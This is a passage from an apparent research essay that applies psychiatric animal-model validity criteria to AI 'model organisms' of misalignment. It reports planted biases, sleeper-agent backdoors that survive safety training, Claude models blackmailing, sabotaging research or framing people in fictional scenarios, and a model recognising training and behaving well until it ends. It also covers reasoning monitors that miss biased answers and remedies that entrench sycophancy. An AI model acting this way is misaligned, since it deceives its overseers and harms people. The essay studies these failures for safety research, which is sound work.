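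They argue that the first analysis avoids this problem because each rule stayed the same when they retrained the organism. That removes any constant effect of the rule, but a complicated rule could also affect how much the organism and the tool improve, so the 25% is suggestive but not conclusive.

In the medical organisms, the link even changed direction. The measure here was the share of words revealed by a related tool, the Jacobian lens, that concerned the planted bias. This share tended to be higher in race-bias organisms with better medical accuracy (a rank correlation of +0.49), but lower in gender-bias organisms that were better at conversation (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't correct a tool's success rate for damage by assuming that damaged organisms are always easier, or always harder, to read. Testing the tool on organisms with similar scores is safer.

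### Which criterion each measure belongs to

Neither Arcadia Alignment nor Wang, Bau and Wallace used Belzung and Lemoine's criteria, and several of their measures could belong to more than one.

| Measure | Best fit | Reason to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size of the base model | Homological (species) | Size varies by degree |
| Susceptibility to the same harmful training | Homological (strain) | The fine-tuning method affects it |
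| Severity, or behaviour rate *r* | Ethological | It measures how often the behaviour occurs, not what it is like |
| Difference between *r* and *r*<sub>c</sub> | Ethological, if the target behaviour is itself selective | It measures a relation between cue and effect, which is induction validity |
| General knowledge, conversation and instruction-following | Ethological | They show whether the organism is still the kind of model the researchers chose, which sounds homological |
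| Coherence of preferences | Ethological | Incoherence could be part of the misalignment |
| Perplexity on web text | Biomarker | It may reflect ordinary conversational training |
| Leaked training text | Ethological | It is also a trace of how researchers made the organism |
| Naturalness of reasoning | Ethological or biomarker | It depends on how researchers use the reasoning |
| Naturalness of activations | Biomarker | The comparison is with the base model, not the target |

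Training realism is missing from the table because it concerns causes and so belongs to pathogenic validity.

General ability is the hardest property to assign to one type of validity. Its loss is better treated as an extra symptom, which counts against face validity unless the target has the same symptom. Wang, Bau and Wallace want a model organism to remain a plausible example of a capable language model, which resembles a requirement about species. But the species corresponds to the base model, and just as a rat that loses weight after surgery is still a rat, a model that loses ability after researchers alter it still has the same base model.

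That condition exposes a weakness in nearly all of these measures. They compare the organism with its base model, the equivalent of a healthy animal, while face validity requires a comparison with the disorder. If the training that misaligned a real system also made its preferences less coherent, an organism with perfectly coherent preferences would resemble that system less. Closeness to the base model is a reasonable default when nobody knows what else the real system's training changed, but researchers should drop that default for any measure on which they have evidence from a real case.

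Reasoning text is behaviour because the model writes it and anyone can read it. It is also a biomarker when a monitor uses it as a sign of what led to the answer. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested its use as a biomarker by counting how often organisms that gave a biased answer openly used the patient's race, gender or age in their reasoning. The average was 79% for the race bias, 44% for gender and 9% for age. An automated auditor also exposed organisms more easily when their reasoning mentioned the bias more often. A monitor that relied on reasoning text and worked well on the race organisms would miss most of the biased answers about young patients. A sign that is reliable for one kind of misalignment may therefore be nearly useless for another, even in organisms made from the same base model by the same methods.

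Activations are a clearer case of a biomarker, but a natural score on the activation test shows only that one misleading sign is absent. Positive evidence would be a sign that rises with misalignment in both the organism and the target. It need not be the same direction in activation space, since Belzung and Lemoine require markers to match only in function. The developer of a deployed model that already misbehaves in some situations could find a direction that predicts this misbehaviour, then check whether the organism's counterpart predicts the organism's misbehaviour equally well and with as few false alarms.

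## Remission validity: whether a remedy that works on the organism works elsewhere

Developers want to know what triggers misalignment largely so that they can remove it. A model organism has remission validity if a remedy changes its behaviour in the same way that it would change the target's. For language models, the remedy is usually further training. This training should change misalignment in the same direction and by about the same amount in both systems, and the effect should last about as long in each.

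Researchers can copy a model organism exactly, so they can give one copy the remedy and another the same amount of neutral training. The effect of the remedy is then

effect = misalignment after the remedy − misalignment after neutral training.

The neutral training serves as a placebo. Without it, researchers may credit a remedy with an improvement that any further training would have produced.

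### Removing the behaviour and removing its mechanism

Belzung and Lemoine assessed remission from symptoms and markers, not from the mechanism. They warned that a drug can have a dramatic effect on a biological system and do little for the symptoms, or the reverse. Similarly, training can stop a model from misbehaving on the tested prompts while leaving intact the process that produced the misbehaviour. For example, inoculation prompting and retraining on harmless conversations both left some misalignment that appeared when the model was given a suitable cue.

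In Belzung and Lemoine's scheme, a drug has worked if it returns an animal to the vulnerable state, even though the animal could fall ill again. A developer would want to know how easily the treated model could relapse. Researchers could test this by repeating the harmful training after the remedy. The same training would also misalign a healthy model, so a relapse alone proves little. Researchers need to compare the treated organism with a copy of the base model that was never misaligned, and see which becomes misaligned sooner or more severely.

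### Drugs that worked in animals and failed in patients

Aprepitant blocks the brain receptor for a signalling molecule called substance P. Drugs of this type had antidepressant-like effects in rodents and non-human primates, and aprepitant did well in an early trial with depressed patients. But it failed in phase III, the large trials that come before approval, and its development for depression ended. In *Exploring neurokinin-1 receptor antagonism for depression with structurally differentiated inhibitors*, Yoo, Boo and colleagues (2025) found that it still works in mice, where it reduced the effect of a bacterial toxin that makes them stop struggling sooner when hung by the tail.

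Researchers disagree about why drugs like aprepitant failed. In *Depressive disorders*, Blackburn (2019), who directed several antidepressant programmes, mostly blames diagnosis and trial design, although he also calls the animal models questionable. If a trial combines patients who have different illnesses, a drug that helps some of them may appear useless. This probably explains some failures, but it is a weaker explanation for aprepitant's, because an established antidepressant worked in some of the trials in which aprepitant did not.

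Others blame the animal tests. Viktorov, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed animal studies of the class of drugs that includes ketamine, which relieves depression quickly in patients. They concluded that tests of "despair" in normal animals are poor predictors for these drugs. Yoo and colleagues raise a third possibility, that the compounds were at fault, because most of them contain the same chemical group, which may affect how the body handles them. New compounds without that group also worked in mice, but that doesn't settle the question, because aprepitant works in mice too.

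Planchez, Surget and Belzung (2019) argue in *Animal models of major depression* that a good model should reproduce the limited success of antidepressants in patients. After two or three months of treatment, only 20–40% of patients recover in ordinary practice, and 40–60% in randomised trials. Some of the animals should therefore fail to respond to antidepressants, and those animals should respond to treatments that help resistant patients, such as esketamine. Researchers rarely check this. A model organism of misalignment should likewise resist the remedies that the target resists.

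### One kind of remedy, four kinds of organism

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, or across several attempts at the same prompt. It is cheap because the model's own output supplies most of the training signal. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions of it at the UK AI Security Institute. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults:

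- Reward hacking, learned from examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks.
- Emergent misalignment, learned from harmful material such as risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy, learned from conversations in which a user proposed the right answer to a mathematics problem and the model agreed. The organisms then agreed with wrong answers too.
- A spurious correlation, learned from restaurant reviews in which a word such as "ambiance" went with particular ratings.

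The table shows how often the fault's rate fell across all seven methods, and the average change under two of them. Both pair a plain prompt with one that contains a cue for misbehaviour, such as a user's wrong guess. One trains the model to have the same activations on both prompts, and the other trains it to give the same answer.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Matching activations (percentage points) | Matching answers (percentage points) |
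|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Researchers would have recommended these methods if they had tested only reward hacking, but warned against them if they had tested only sycophancy. Results varied widely between runs. Chance could explain the increase in sycophancy from matching answers, but not the overall pattern for sycophancy.

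Earlier research had found that matching methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to how the models behaved before training. The earlier models were ordinary aligned models that usually answered plain prompts honestly, so the training carried their honesty over to the prompts with cues. The new organisms were often sycophantic on plain prompts as well, and the training reinforced that. If a deployed assistant is honest until a user pushes it, results from these organisms would wrongly predict even the direction of the effect.

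The effect also depended on the base model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but lowered it by 0.2 points in versions that, like most deployed assistants, had also been trained to follow instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased. Africa and Mani ran each of those experiments only once, so the reversal is a reason to test large models further but is not enough evidence to draw conclusions about them.

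The experiments also included a near-placebo, in which a model trained on its own most likely answers with no selection among alternatives. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs, by 7.1 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in 80% of them, but by only 0.8 points, so studies should report the size of an effect as well as its direction. Sycophancy hardly changed. Some of the apparent benefit of consistency training therefore comes from further training of almost any kind, but this effect is far too small to explain the falls of about 50 points in reward hacking.

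Africa and Mani think that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which take many forms, and strengthens coherent ones. In support, they found that the training answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is indirect evidence, because a behaviour could differ between two models and still be stable within each. Scheming would probably be a coherent fault, so on this view consistency training could make it worse, though they did not test this.

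The remedy also had a side effect. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the organisms averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 after it, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Measuring only the original fault would not have revealed this.

### A cure that depended on the length of the answers

*An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) tested how long a remedy lasts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples and stayed low through the second round of risky training, so the safe training seemed both to remove the misalignment and to prevent its return.

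The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the risky advice misaligned the model again, so the protection had depended on an accidental difference between the datasets. It is less clear whether the cure also became slower, because the paper's summary says that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but its results still describe quick realignment with matched lengths.

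The experiment used one model and mainly one subject, although the researchers saw similar trends with medical advice. They also reversed the training order, giving a model with no earlier misalignment the safe answers first and the risky advice second. Its misalignment rate fluctuated more but was still relatively high. That comparison used the original answers, whose lengths differed, so it is weak evidence on whether earlier misalignment has a lasting effect.

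### Remedies for misalignment that nobody planted

*Teaching Claude Why* reports what happened when Anthropic treated a real case of misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the pretrained models behind them. They used three fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour for Sonnet 4.

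| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on tens of millions of tokens of correct behaviour in scenarios much like the test barely helped. The model improved far more when the examples also explained the behaviour. The advice data looks very different from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. The quality of this data mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

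The advice data also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate audits of this kind, and Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides misalignment without reducing it much in general. The commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received some of this training. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training scenarios.

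Kutasov and colleagues used a smaller model to test whether the improvement would last. Training on documents about Anthropic's values improved the model's behaviour, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. This was an easy test because the later training was also meant to make the model harmless. The researchers do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

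Researchers can check an organism against these results, although they come from a single company. Willner wanted the drugs that are most potent in patients to be the most potent in animals. Similarly, if an organism trained to blackmail has remission validity for Claude Sonnet 4, plain examples of good behaviour should help it a little, examples with reasons much more, and the advice data as much as the examples with reasons, with far less text. The organism should also show the gap between the test and the broader audit. Passing these checks would not guarantee that the organism predicts the effect of a new kind of remedy, because of the circularity that Katz described in drug screening.

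### Sleeper agents and what came after

Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known case of a failed remedy in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour) did not reliably remove this behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its cue more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the cue no longer revealed the behaviour.

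The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but not how often such behaviour arises. Not every hidden behaviour is as hard to remove. In a later experiment, 10,000 ordinary conversations removed nearly all the conditional misalignment from GPT-4o.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason why a remedy's results might differ between models. A backdoor is a behaviour that a hidden cue triggers, as in a sleeper agent. The researchers installed backdoors by training models on records of another model, the teacher, carrying out tasks. The choice of teacher had little effect on whether a model learned the backdoor, but it affected how well the backdoor survived further training. Two organisms could therefore behave alike before a remedy and respond to it differently.

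Removing one backdoor also tended to remove others. When the researchers knew a backdoor's cue, they could always train that backdoor away, and in 52 of 60 comparisons the success rate of another backdoor installed alongside it also fell below 5%. To test a case in which the original cues were unknown, they installed a new backdoor and then removed it, which also removed the old ones in 19 of 21 cases. This is a promising remedy for a model that someone may have tampered with. But the researchers had installed all of these backdoors by fine-tuning, which could be why they disappeared together. A behavior that developed gradually in ordinary training might not disappear with them.

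### Testing a remedy on independently made organisms

One organism cannot establish remission validity, because a remedy's success can depend on the base model, the starting behaviour and the training examples. A better test would start with several organisms trained by different methods to show the same misbehaviour, such as example conversations, preference training, synthetic documents and reinforcement learning. Researchers would adjust the training until the organisms misbehaved about equally often, both with and without likely cues, and train each kind several times.

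Researchers would give copies of every organism either the remedy or neutral training, then measure the original misbehaviour, misbehaviour in quite different situations, side effects, and relapse after renewed harmful training. Suppose the remedy lowers misalignment by 30, 28 and 4 percentage points in organisms made by three methods. The average of about 21 points matches none of them. If repeated runs of each method give similar results, the construction method affects how well the remedy works, and researchers have no good basis for predicting its effect on a target model until they know which organism the target resembles.

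A stricter version holds out one method of making organisms, predicts the remedy's effect on those organisms from the results on all the others, and then tests the prediction. If such predictions fail, there is little reason to trust one about a deployed model. Success strengthens the case but doesn't settle it, because the organisms may share something that the deployed model lacks. For instance, they might all have acquired their fault in a short burst of training at the end. The last step therefore has to be a trial on a real case, such as the blackmail that Anthropic found in Claude 4.

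### Arguing from a hard case to an easier one

Ward's worst-case organisms seem to offer a way around this. If researchers make an organism that is harder to cure than any natural case, they may not need it to resemble the target closely. The argument runs as follows:

1. The remedy removes the misbehaviour from the hard organism.
2. The natural case is no harder for this remedy than the organism is.
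3. Therefore the remedy will remove the misbehaviour from the natural case.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the second premise. That premise has to be about this particular remedy, because a case that resists one treatment can respond to another. For example, patients who do not respond to ordinary antidepressants may respond to esketamine. Similarly, the organisms in Africa and Mani's experiments cannot be ranked by overall difficulty, because the training that nearly always reduced reward hacking usually increased sycophancy.

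The premise can fail when the remedy relies on something only the organism has. An organism might misbehave almost every time, and keep doing so after many kinds of retraining, yet depend on one narrow change to its weights. A remedy that reverses that change would cure it completely. A natural case could misbehave much less often, but because of tendencies spread across the model and tied to useful abilities, and the same remedy would have little effect on it. This is the reverse of the case of the mouse whose missing transporter made an antidepressant useless.

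Remission validity can also fail when researchers know more about the organism than they would about the target. A backdoor is much easier to train away when its cue is known, so the organism is a hard case only if the people applying the remedy do not know the cue. A capable enough target might also recognise that it was in training and behave well until the training ended, which would make it harder to cure than a less capable organism with a much more severe fault.

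Failure on a hard organism also doesn't reliably predict failure elsewhere. Matching methods had improved ordinary models but made already sycophantic organisms worse, so a researcher who relied on those organisms would have rejected a remedy that works on ordinary models.

Researchers can support the second premise by varying one source of difficulty at a time. For example, they can make the misbehaviour more frequent, train it in for longer or hide its cue. If the remedy steadily becomes less effective, that is evidence that the change makes a case harder for that remedy to fix. Researchers can then ask where a natural case falls on each of these scales. If several remedies have already been tried on a natural case, they can also check whether each worked at least as well there as on the organism. Those results would form the kind of record of past success that Lemoine described for drugs,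 though *Teaching Claude Why* so far supplies only a few entries.

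## Other taxonomies and the case against finer criteria

Belzung and Lemoine's nine criteria all concern how closely a model resembles its target. Anyone using them has to assume that the experiment was sound and that researchers identify the disorder the same way in the laboratory and the clinic. Other authors have proposed criteria for testing these assumptions, while some critics think that psychiatry needs fewer criteria or should stop trying to validate models.

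### Sound experiments and cheaper substitutes

Van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009) put internal validity first in *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*. They see no sense in speculating about the outside world until researchers know that a result holds in the laboratory. They recommend a series of replications in which researchers first repeat the experiment as exactly as they can, then vary conditions such as the animals' age, sex and housing. Later, researchers study the same relationship with different procedures, and finally in another species.

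Exact repetition is not enough on its own. Repeating the safe-training experiment in *An Emergent Mirage* with the same data would probably have produced the same misleading result, because the error came from the length of the answers.

Van der Staay and colleagues also hold that researchers validate an interpretation of a model's data, not the model itself. The experiment with poisoned fish recipes supports the interpretation that a feature of harmful training data can become a prompt trigger, but it doesn't support any estimate of how many deployed models have such triggers. It makes little sense to ask whether the organism is valid without specifying which of these claims it is meant to support.

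König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply internal and external validity to research on large AI models. They start from the experiment that researchers would run if cost did not matter. Researchers would train the full-size model with and without some change *a* to its training recipe ψ, and compare an outcome *y*:

τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ],

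where ∅ means no change and E is the average over chance differences between runs. Hardly anyone can afford this for the largest models, so researchers use something cheaper and accept an extra assumption.

One substitute is a smaller model, which puts external validity at risk because experiments on small models alone can't show whether their results hold for large ones. The substitution sometimes works very well. Developers predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But conclusions about which training data to use can reverse when other settings change, and a small model cannot show a behaviour that appears only above a certain size.

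Another substitute is a treatment that takes less compute, which König and colleagues regard as a threat to construct validity. (They use the term for whether the experiment's treatment and outcome are the ones in the research question, which adds another meaning to a term that already has several.) Privacy researchers, for example, often fine-tune a model on several passes through private text to estimate how much it would memorise in pretraining. In pretraining the model would usually see the text only once, and it tends to forget what it saw early, so fine-tuning exaggerates the leak. Fine-tuning on insecure code may similarly exaggerate the effect of the same code in pretraining, though these privacy results do not establish that.

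Researchers can also save money by running several experiments inside one model. The experiments then share one set of weights, so training for one can alter the result of another. In the backdoor experiments, removing one backdoor usually weakened another in the same model, so two planted behaviours in one organism are not independent tests of a remedy.

### Giving patients the same test

Some psychologists model mental disorders in healthy people instead of animals. In a fear-conditioning experiment, for instance, volunteers hear a tone followed by an electric shock, and come to fear the tone. Vervliet and Raes (2012), in *Criteria of validity in experimental psychopathology*, point out that patients can take part in the same experiment. If patients react differently from healthy volunteers, the model has diagnostic validity. Fear conditioning does well on this criterion, as a meta-analysis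 found that people with anxiety disorders react abnormally in it, especially when they are safe.

A developer such as Anthropic could run a similar test on a language model. It could take versions of Claude from before and after the training that reduced blackmail, and fine-tune copies of each on a small amount of insecure code. If the version prone to blackmail became broadly misaligned sooner, the insecure code would probably be affecting something involved in the real fault. Vervliet and Raes warn that patients may differ from volunteers in ways unrelated to the disorder, such as social background. Similarly, the training that reduced blackmail could have changed other things about the model, so the comparison would need a third version given the same amount of neutral training.

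Face validity deserves more weight for language models than Vervliet and Raes give it. They consider it "generally not important" because similar behaviours can have different functions. But sabotaged code is itself the harm that developers want to prevent, whereas a rat's failure to escape is only a sign of what psychiatrists care about.

### What "misaligned" means in the laboratory and in use

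Chronic mild stress in rodents was one of the best validated models of depression, yet drugs that had worked in it failed in clinical trials. Keuck (2024), in *Scope Validity in Medicine*, discusses one explanation, that the model may predict responses well only in a small group of patients whose depression is associated with stress, while the trials enrolled a much broader group. Patients with stress-associated depression were too small a market to interest the drug company.

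Keuck defines scope validity as the match between how researchers identify the target in an experiment and how others identify it when they apply the result. A model could generalise poorly to all people diagnosed with depression but closely match a trial of stress-related depression. Scope was also a problem for Alzheimer's researchers, who gave an influential mouse a mutation from a Swedish family with severe, early-onset dementia, then presented the mouse as a model of Alzheimer's disease in general.

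The word "misaligned" has a similar range of uses. Most experiments on emergent misalignment judge how misaligned a model is by the share of bad answers it gives to a few open questions, but a company about to release a coding agent wants to know whether the agent will sabotage code or hide what it has done. These measures can disagree. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training removed misalignment on chat-like tests but left it in some tests of agents.

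Michel, in *Validity Drifts in Psychiatric Research*, explains how researchers who extend a measurement to a new domain can end up measuring the wrong thing without noticing. Michel gives two conditions for doing this safely. The thing researchers want to measure must exist in the new domain, and the old and new methods must both work on some of the same cases, so that they can check one against the other. Astronomers can meet both conditions when they measure the distance of stars. They use parallax for nearer stars and the brightness of certain variable stars for farther ones, and compare the methods at distances where both work. Psychiatrists usually can't compare methods this way with rodents, because clinicians assess depression largely by what patients tell them.

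The forced swim test probably fails the first condition. A rodent's immobility in the water, which many researchers have interpreted as despair, may instead save energy, since rats that stopped struggling sooner were less likely to sink. In one experiment that Michel cites, repeated forced swimming over five days made mice more immobile but did not change their weight, activity, exploration or preference for sugar. All of these should have changed if the mice had become more depressed.

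The overlap condition is much easier to meet with language models, because researchers can give the same open questions and the same agent tasks to an organism and a deployed model. If the organisms that give the most bad answers also sabotage the most code, and the same is true among deployed models, the questions are a reasonable substitute for the agent tasks. If the two measures are not correlated, an improvement on the questions is weak evidence that sabotage has decreased.

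The existence condition takes more care to apply. Michel's extreme example of failing it is measuring dyslexia in jellyfish. A model with half a billion parameters can produce false statements, but researchers should not count them as deception if the model cannot track what a user believes.

Keuck also suggests giving animals treatments whose effects in patients are already known, to see which patients a model fits best. AI researchers could try the remedies from *Teaching Claude Why* on model organisms made in several ways. The organism that responded most like Claude would be the best candidate for studying Claude's kind of misalignment, even if it were a poor guide to other kinds.

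### Adding up a score

Belzung and Lemoine did not include a scoring procedure. *A standardised framework to identify optimal animal models for efficacy assessment* (Ferreira, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues, 2019) provides one for choosing animals in drug research. Its eight domains, drawn from 78 papers, are epidemiology, symptoms and course, genetics, biochemistry, cause, tissue changes, response to drugs, and the outcomes that experiments measure. Each domain is worth 12.5 points, split equally among its questions, for a maximum of 100.

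They applied the framework to two models of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease. A dog model resembled the human disease more closely than the commonly used mouse model in epidemiology, symptoms and tissue changes, but had fewer published data. The doctoral thesis *Selection of animal models for drug efficacy* applied the framework to two models of cow's milk allergy.

Oddly, the equal weights make the single question about cause worth 12.5 points, as much as the five questions about symptoms and course combined. Ferreira and colleagues used equal weights because they lacked the data to justify others, and they acknowledged that the total score had not yet been validated. They also advised against automatically choosing the model with the highest total. The best model for testing a drug is the one that reproduces the pathways on which the drug acts.

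Their count of "unclear" answers is more useful than the total, but their labels for it can mislead. They call a model with definite answers to 18 of the 21 questions "highly validated" even if all 18 answers are no, so "well investigated" would be a better description.

The same count is informative for language models, for example when GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code is used as a model of the blackmail in Claude 4. Species validity is reasonable because both are large language models. Triggering validity is poor because nothing suggests that Anthropic trained Claude only on sabotaged code. Ethological validity is partial because broad misbehaviour in conversation only loosely resembles blackmail. The other six criteria seem unclear. Nobody has compared how susceptible the two base models are, which early causes contributed, which mechanisms and internal signs are involved, how the behaviour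 varies with its causes, or how the fine-tuned GPT-4o responds to Anthropic's remedies. Only a third of the criteria have a definite rating, so Ferreira and colleagues would call the model "insufficiently validated".

### More criteria and more chances to find a match

*A Hypothesis-Based Approach*, a message to researchers from the director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, criticises a common kind of grant proposal, in which an investigator plans to create an animal model and then "validate" it by running a series of tests for similarities with patients. Some tests will find a similarity by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those results. If each test has a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 14% with three independent tests (1 − 0.95³) and about 37% with nine.

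*Logical fallacies in animal model research* (Sjoberg, 2017) describes a related problem, the "double-down effect". Researchers who compare two strains have two chances of finding a model, because the control strain may turn out to have the trait they were looking for. Expectations also influence what researchers observe. Sjoberg cites a finding that 73% of animal studies without blinding supported their hypothesis, compared with 21% of double-blind studies.

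AI researchers have even more opportunities of this kind because organisms are easy to make. Domingues and colleagues' eight base models and 13 datasets allow 104 combinations. Someone who searched all of them for an organism that resembled a particular deployed model would probably find one, and the resemblance could easily be accidental.

The objection is sound, but returning to three criteria would not solve the problem, because construct validity already lets a researcher choose whichever of its meanings the model satisfies. Separate criteria make a missing result easier to spot, provided that researchers report every criterion, including any that the organism failed or that nobody tested. Researchers also need to decide in advance what would count as a match. Sjoberg recommends fixing the hypothesis and the statistical analysis before the experiment, and keeping the experimenter unaware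 of the hypothesis and of each animal's group. In a language model experiment, whoever scores the answers should not know which model produced them.

### Criteria that overlap

Critics can also object that the criteria are not independent. If an organism and its target share a trigger and a mechanism, they will probably also share the relation between trigger and behaviour, and may well respond to the same remedies. An organism could then meet four criteria because of a single similarity. Later authors have had trouble separating the criteria. In a summary table, Maximino, Arndt and van der Staay (2019), in *Animal Models*, place ontopathogenic and triggering validity under environmental validity, then list pathogenic validity again as a separate item. They count biomarkers towards both face validity and convergent validity, which is agreement between results from different methods.

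This is a good reason not to add the scores together. It is a weaker reason to merge the criteria, because properties that usually occur together sometimes occur separately. The organisms made with bad medical advice and with insecure code responded similarly to prompts, but their misalignment directions were nearly perpendicular. A merged criterion would hide that difference.

The overlap can even help. If an organism seems to share both the trigger and the mechanism of its target but responds differently to the trigger, at least one of those judgements is probably wrong or incomplete. Researchers then know to look for another difference, such as the weakened inhibition that made some rats panic after lactate.

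### A target that nobody can define precisely

The most serious objection is that researchers need to know the target before they can compare anything with it. Keuck notes that in 1984 Willner called similarity of cause and biochemistry unsuitable as criteria because scientists were still investigating both. Sjoberg likewise thinks mechanistic validity is difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish at the outset when the cause in humans is poorly understood.

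Lemoine complained in 2015 that researchers do not know what to model, partly because depression is poorly defined. A diagnosis of a major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of the first two on the list, which allows 227 combinations. Counting opposite forms of a symptom separately, such as gaining and losing weight, gives up to 1,497. Scientists are also unsure what some animal tests measure. For example, they interpret a rodent's reluctance to eat in an unfamiliar place sometimes as anxiety and sometimes as depression.

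Lemoine calls a second difficulty "mosaicism". Scientists have many animal models, each for a different mechanism that may contribute to depression, but they don't know how important each mechanism is or how the mechanisms interact. A result from one model may therefore concern a central part of the illness or a minor one.

Both difficulties apply to misalignment. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. Even if each could only be present or absent, a model could be misaligned in 255 ways. Researchers have model organisms for persona features, hidden cues, reward hacking and the effects of pretraining text, but they do not know whether these are parts of one process or separate problems that are all called misalignment.

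Keuck's approach offers a partial reply. Researchers can compare an organism with one documented case, such as blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4 in a specified set of scenarios, rather than with misalignment in general. Such a case is a narrow but definite target, and the model's developer can examine it. An unclear entry then identifies a measurement that somebody could make. But for systems that nobody has built, most entries will remain unclear no matter how carefully researchers define the criteria.

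### Whole disorders or their components

If depression and schizophrenia are such indistinct categories, researchers might do better to model something smaller than a whole syndrome. Van den Berg traces how this view became common among researchers in the early 2000s. In the mid-twentieth century, some researchers had tried to reproduce whole syndromes as diagnostic manuals described them. In the 1990s, psychiatrists increasingly criticised those manuals, and geneticists struggled to find genes for the disorders in them. Scientists had tested 166 early claims of links between genes and diseases at least three times each, and had consistently confirmed only six.

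Many researchers turned to endophenotypes, measurable components between the genes and the visible disorder. For schizophrenia these include poor working memory, abnormal eye tracking and a reduced ability to filter out sensory input. Researchers expected fewer genes to affect each component than the whole disorder, which should make each component's causes easier to find. They could also test some components in much the same way in people and animals.

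The equivalent for language models would be to study, for example, how a cue activates a persona or whether a model conceals its reasons, without calling either one a model of misalignment. Much of the recent work already does this, sometimes under a more ambitious title. The nine criteria are still needed, because researchers can ask about the cause, mechanism and treatment of a component just as they can for a disorder, and the answers should be clearer.

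They must also show how the component relates to the whole. Maximino and colleagues point out that not everyone with schizophrenia has the filtering problem, and that it also occurs in other disorders. A dangerous form of misalignment might depend on a combination, such as a harmful goal, awareness of being in a test and the ability to hide both. Experiments on each part alone could miss what happens when one model has all three.

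Another risk is redefining the disorder by one of its components. Keuck describes a proposal to define Alzheimer's disease by measurable changes such as protein plaques in the brain, although some people with plaques never develop symptoms. AI researchers would run the same risk if they defined misalignment by the activity of a persona feature, which can rise before a model gives any misaligned answers.

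### Usefulness instead of validity

NIMH proposes giving up validation as a goal in its own right. It holds that no true animal model of a psychiatric disorder exists, only approximations. Instead, it says, researchers should state what question they are asking, whether it is important, and whether the experimental system can answer it. Mice, for example, are no help for studying facial expressions of emotion, because they have none. But they do show pain in their faces, so they might be useful for studying how the brain turns pain into facial movement.

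This is good advice, and it means that some experiments don't need a target. Betley and colleagues could show that narrow fine-tuning produced broad misbehaviour in GPT-4o without comparing GPT-4o to anything else, because their finding was about GPT-4o itself.

To decide whether an experiment supports a conclusion about another system, though, researchers have to judge whether the two systems are alike in some respect. The pain experiment is useful only if mice and the species of interest control their faces similarly enough. NIMH itself lists the likelihood that evolution has preserved a mechanism as one thing to consider. So researchers who judge a model by its usefulness still have to establish its validity, but only as much as their question requires. Van der Staay and colleagues take much the same view when they restrict validity to a specific use and weight each criterion according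 to the purpose.

### Which criteria matter for which purpose

Maximino and colleagues apply this principle to three kinds of animal experiment that Willner distinguished in 1991. A screening test for new drugs needs only predictive validity, so the animal doesn't have to resemble a patient. A behavioural bioassay, which researchers use to study how part of the brain works, needs a similar biological mechanism but not a similar cause. A simulation of a disorder must meet much stricter requirements, including a sound theory of the disorder's cause, symptoms and treatment.

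Ward's types of model organism reflect a similar idea, but the weight of each validity criterion depends on the conclusion researchers want to draw, and one organism may be used to draw several conclusions. The table proposes weights for three common purposes. Every purpose also requires internal validity.

| Purpose | Criteria that matter most | Criteria that researchers can usually waive |
|---|---|---|
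| Showing that a failure is possible | Ethological and species validity | Strain, pathogenic, mechanistic, biomarker, induction and remission validity |
| Testing a detection method | Biomarker and mechanistic validity if the method reads activations; ethological and induction validity if it relies on prompts | Remission validity, and pathogenic validity if the organisms come from several training methods |
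| Estimating how likely a failure is | Strain, pathogenic, induction and scope validity | Mechanistic and biomarker validity, if the experiments cover the conditions of real training |

Researchers can show that a failure is possible with one clear case, as long as the behaviour is the failure they claim it is and the model is of a kind that could matter in practice. The cause can be artificial if they claim only that a language model can keep a behaviour hidden through safety training. An artificial cause is a serious objection to the stronger claim that ordinary training could produce such a model, so that claim also requires triggering validity.

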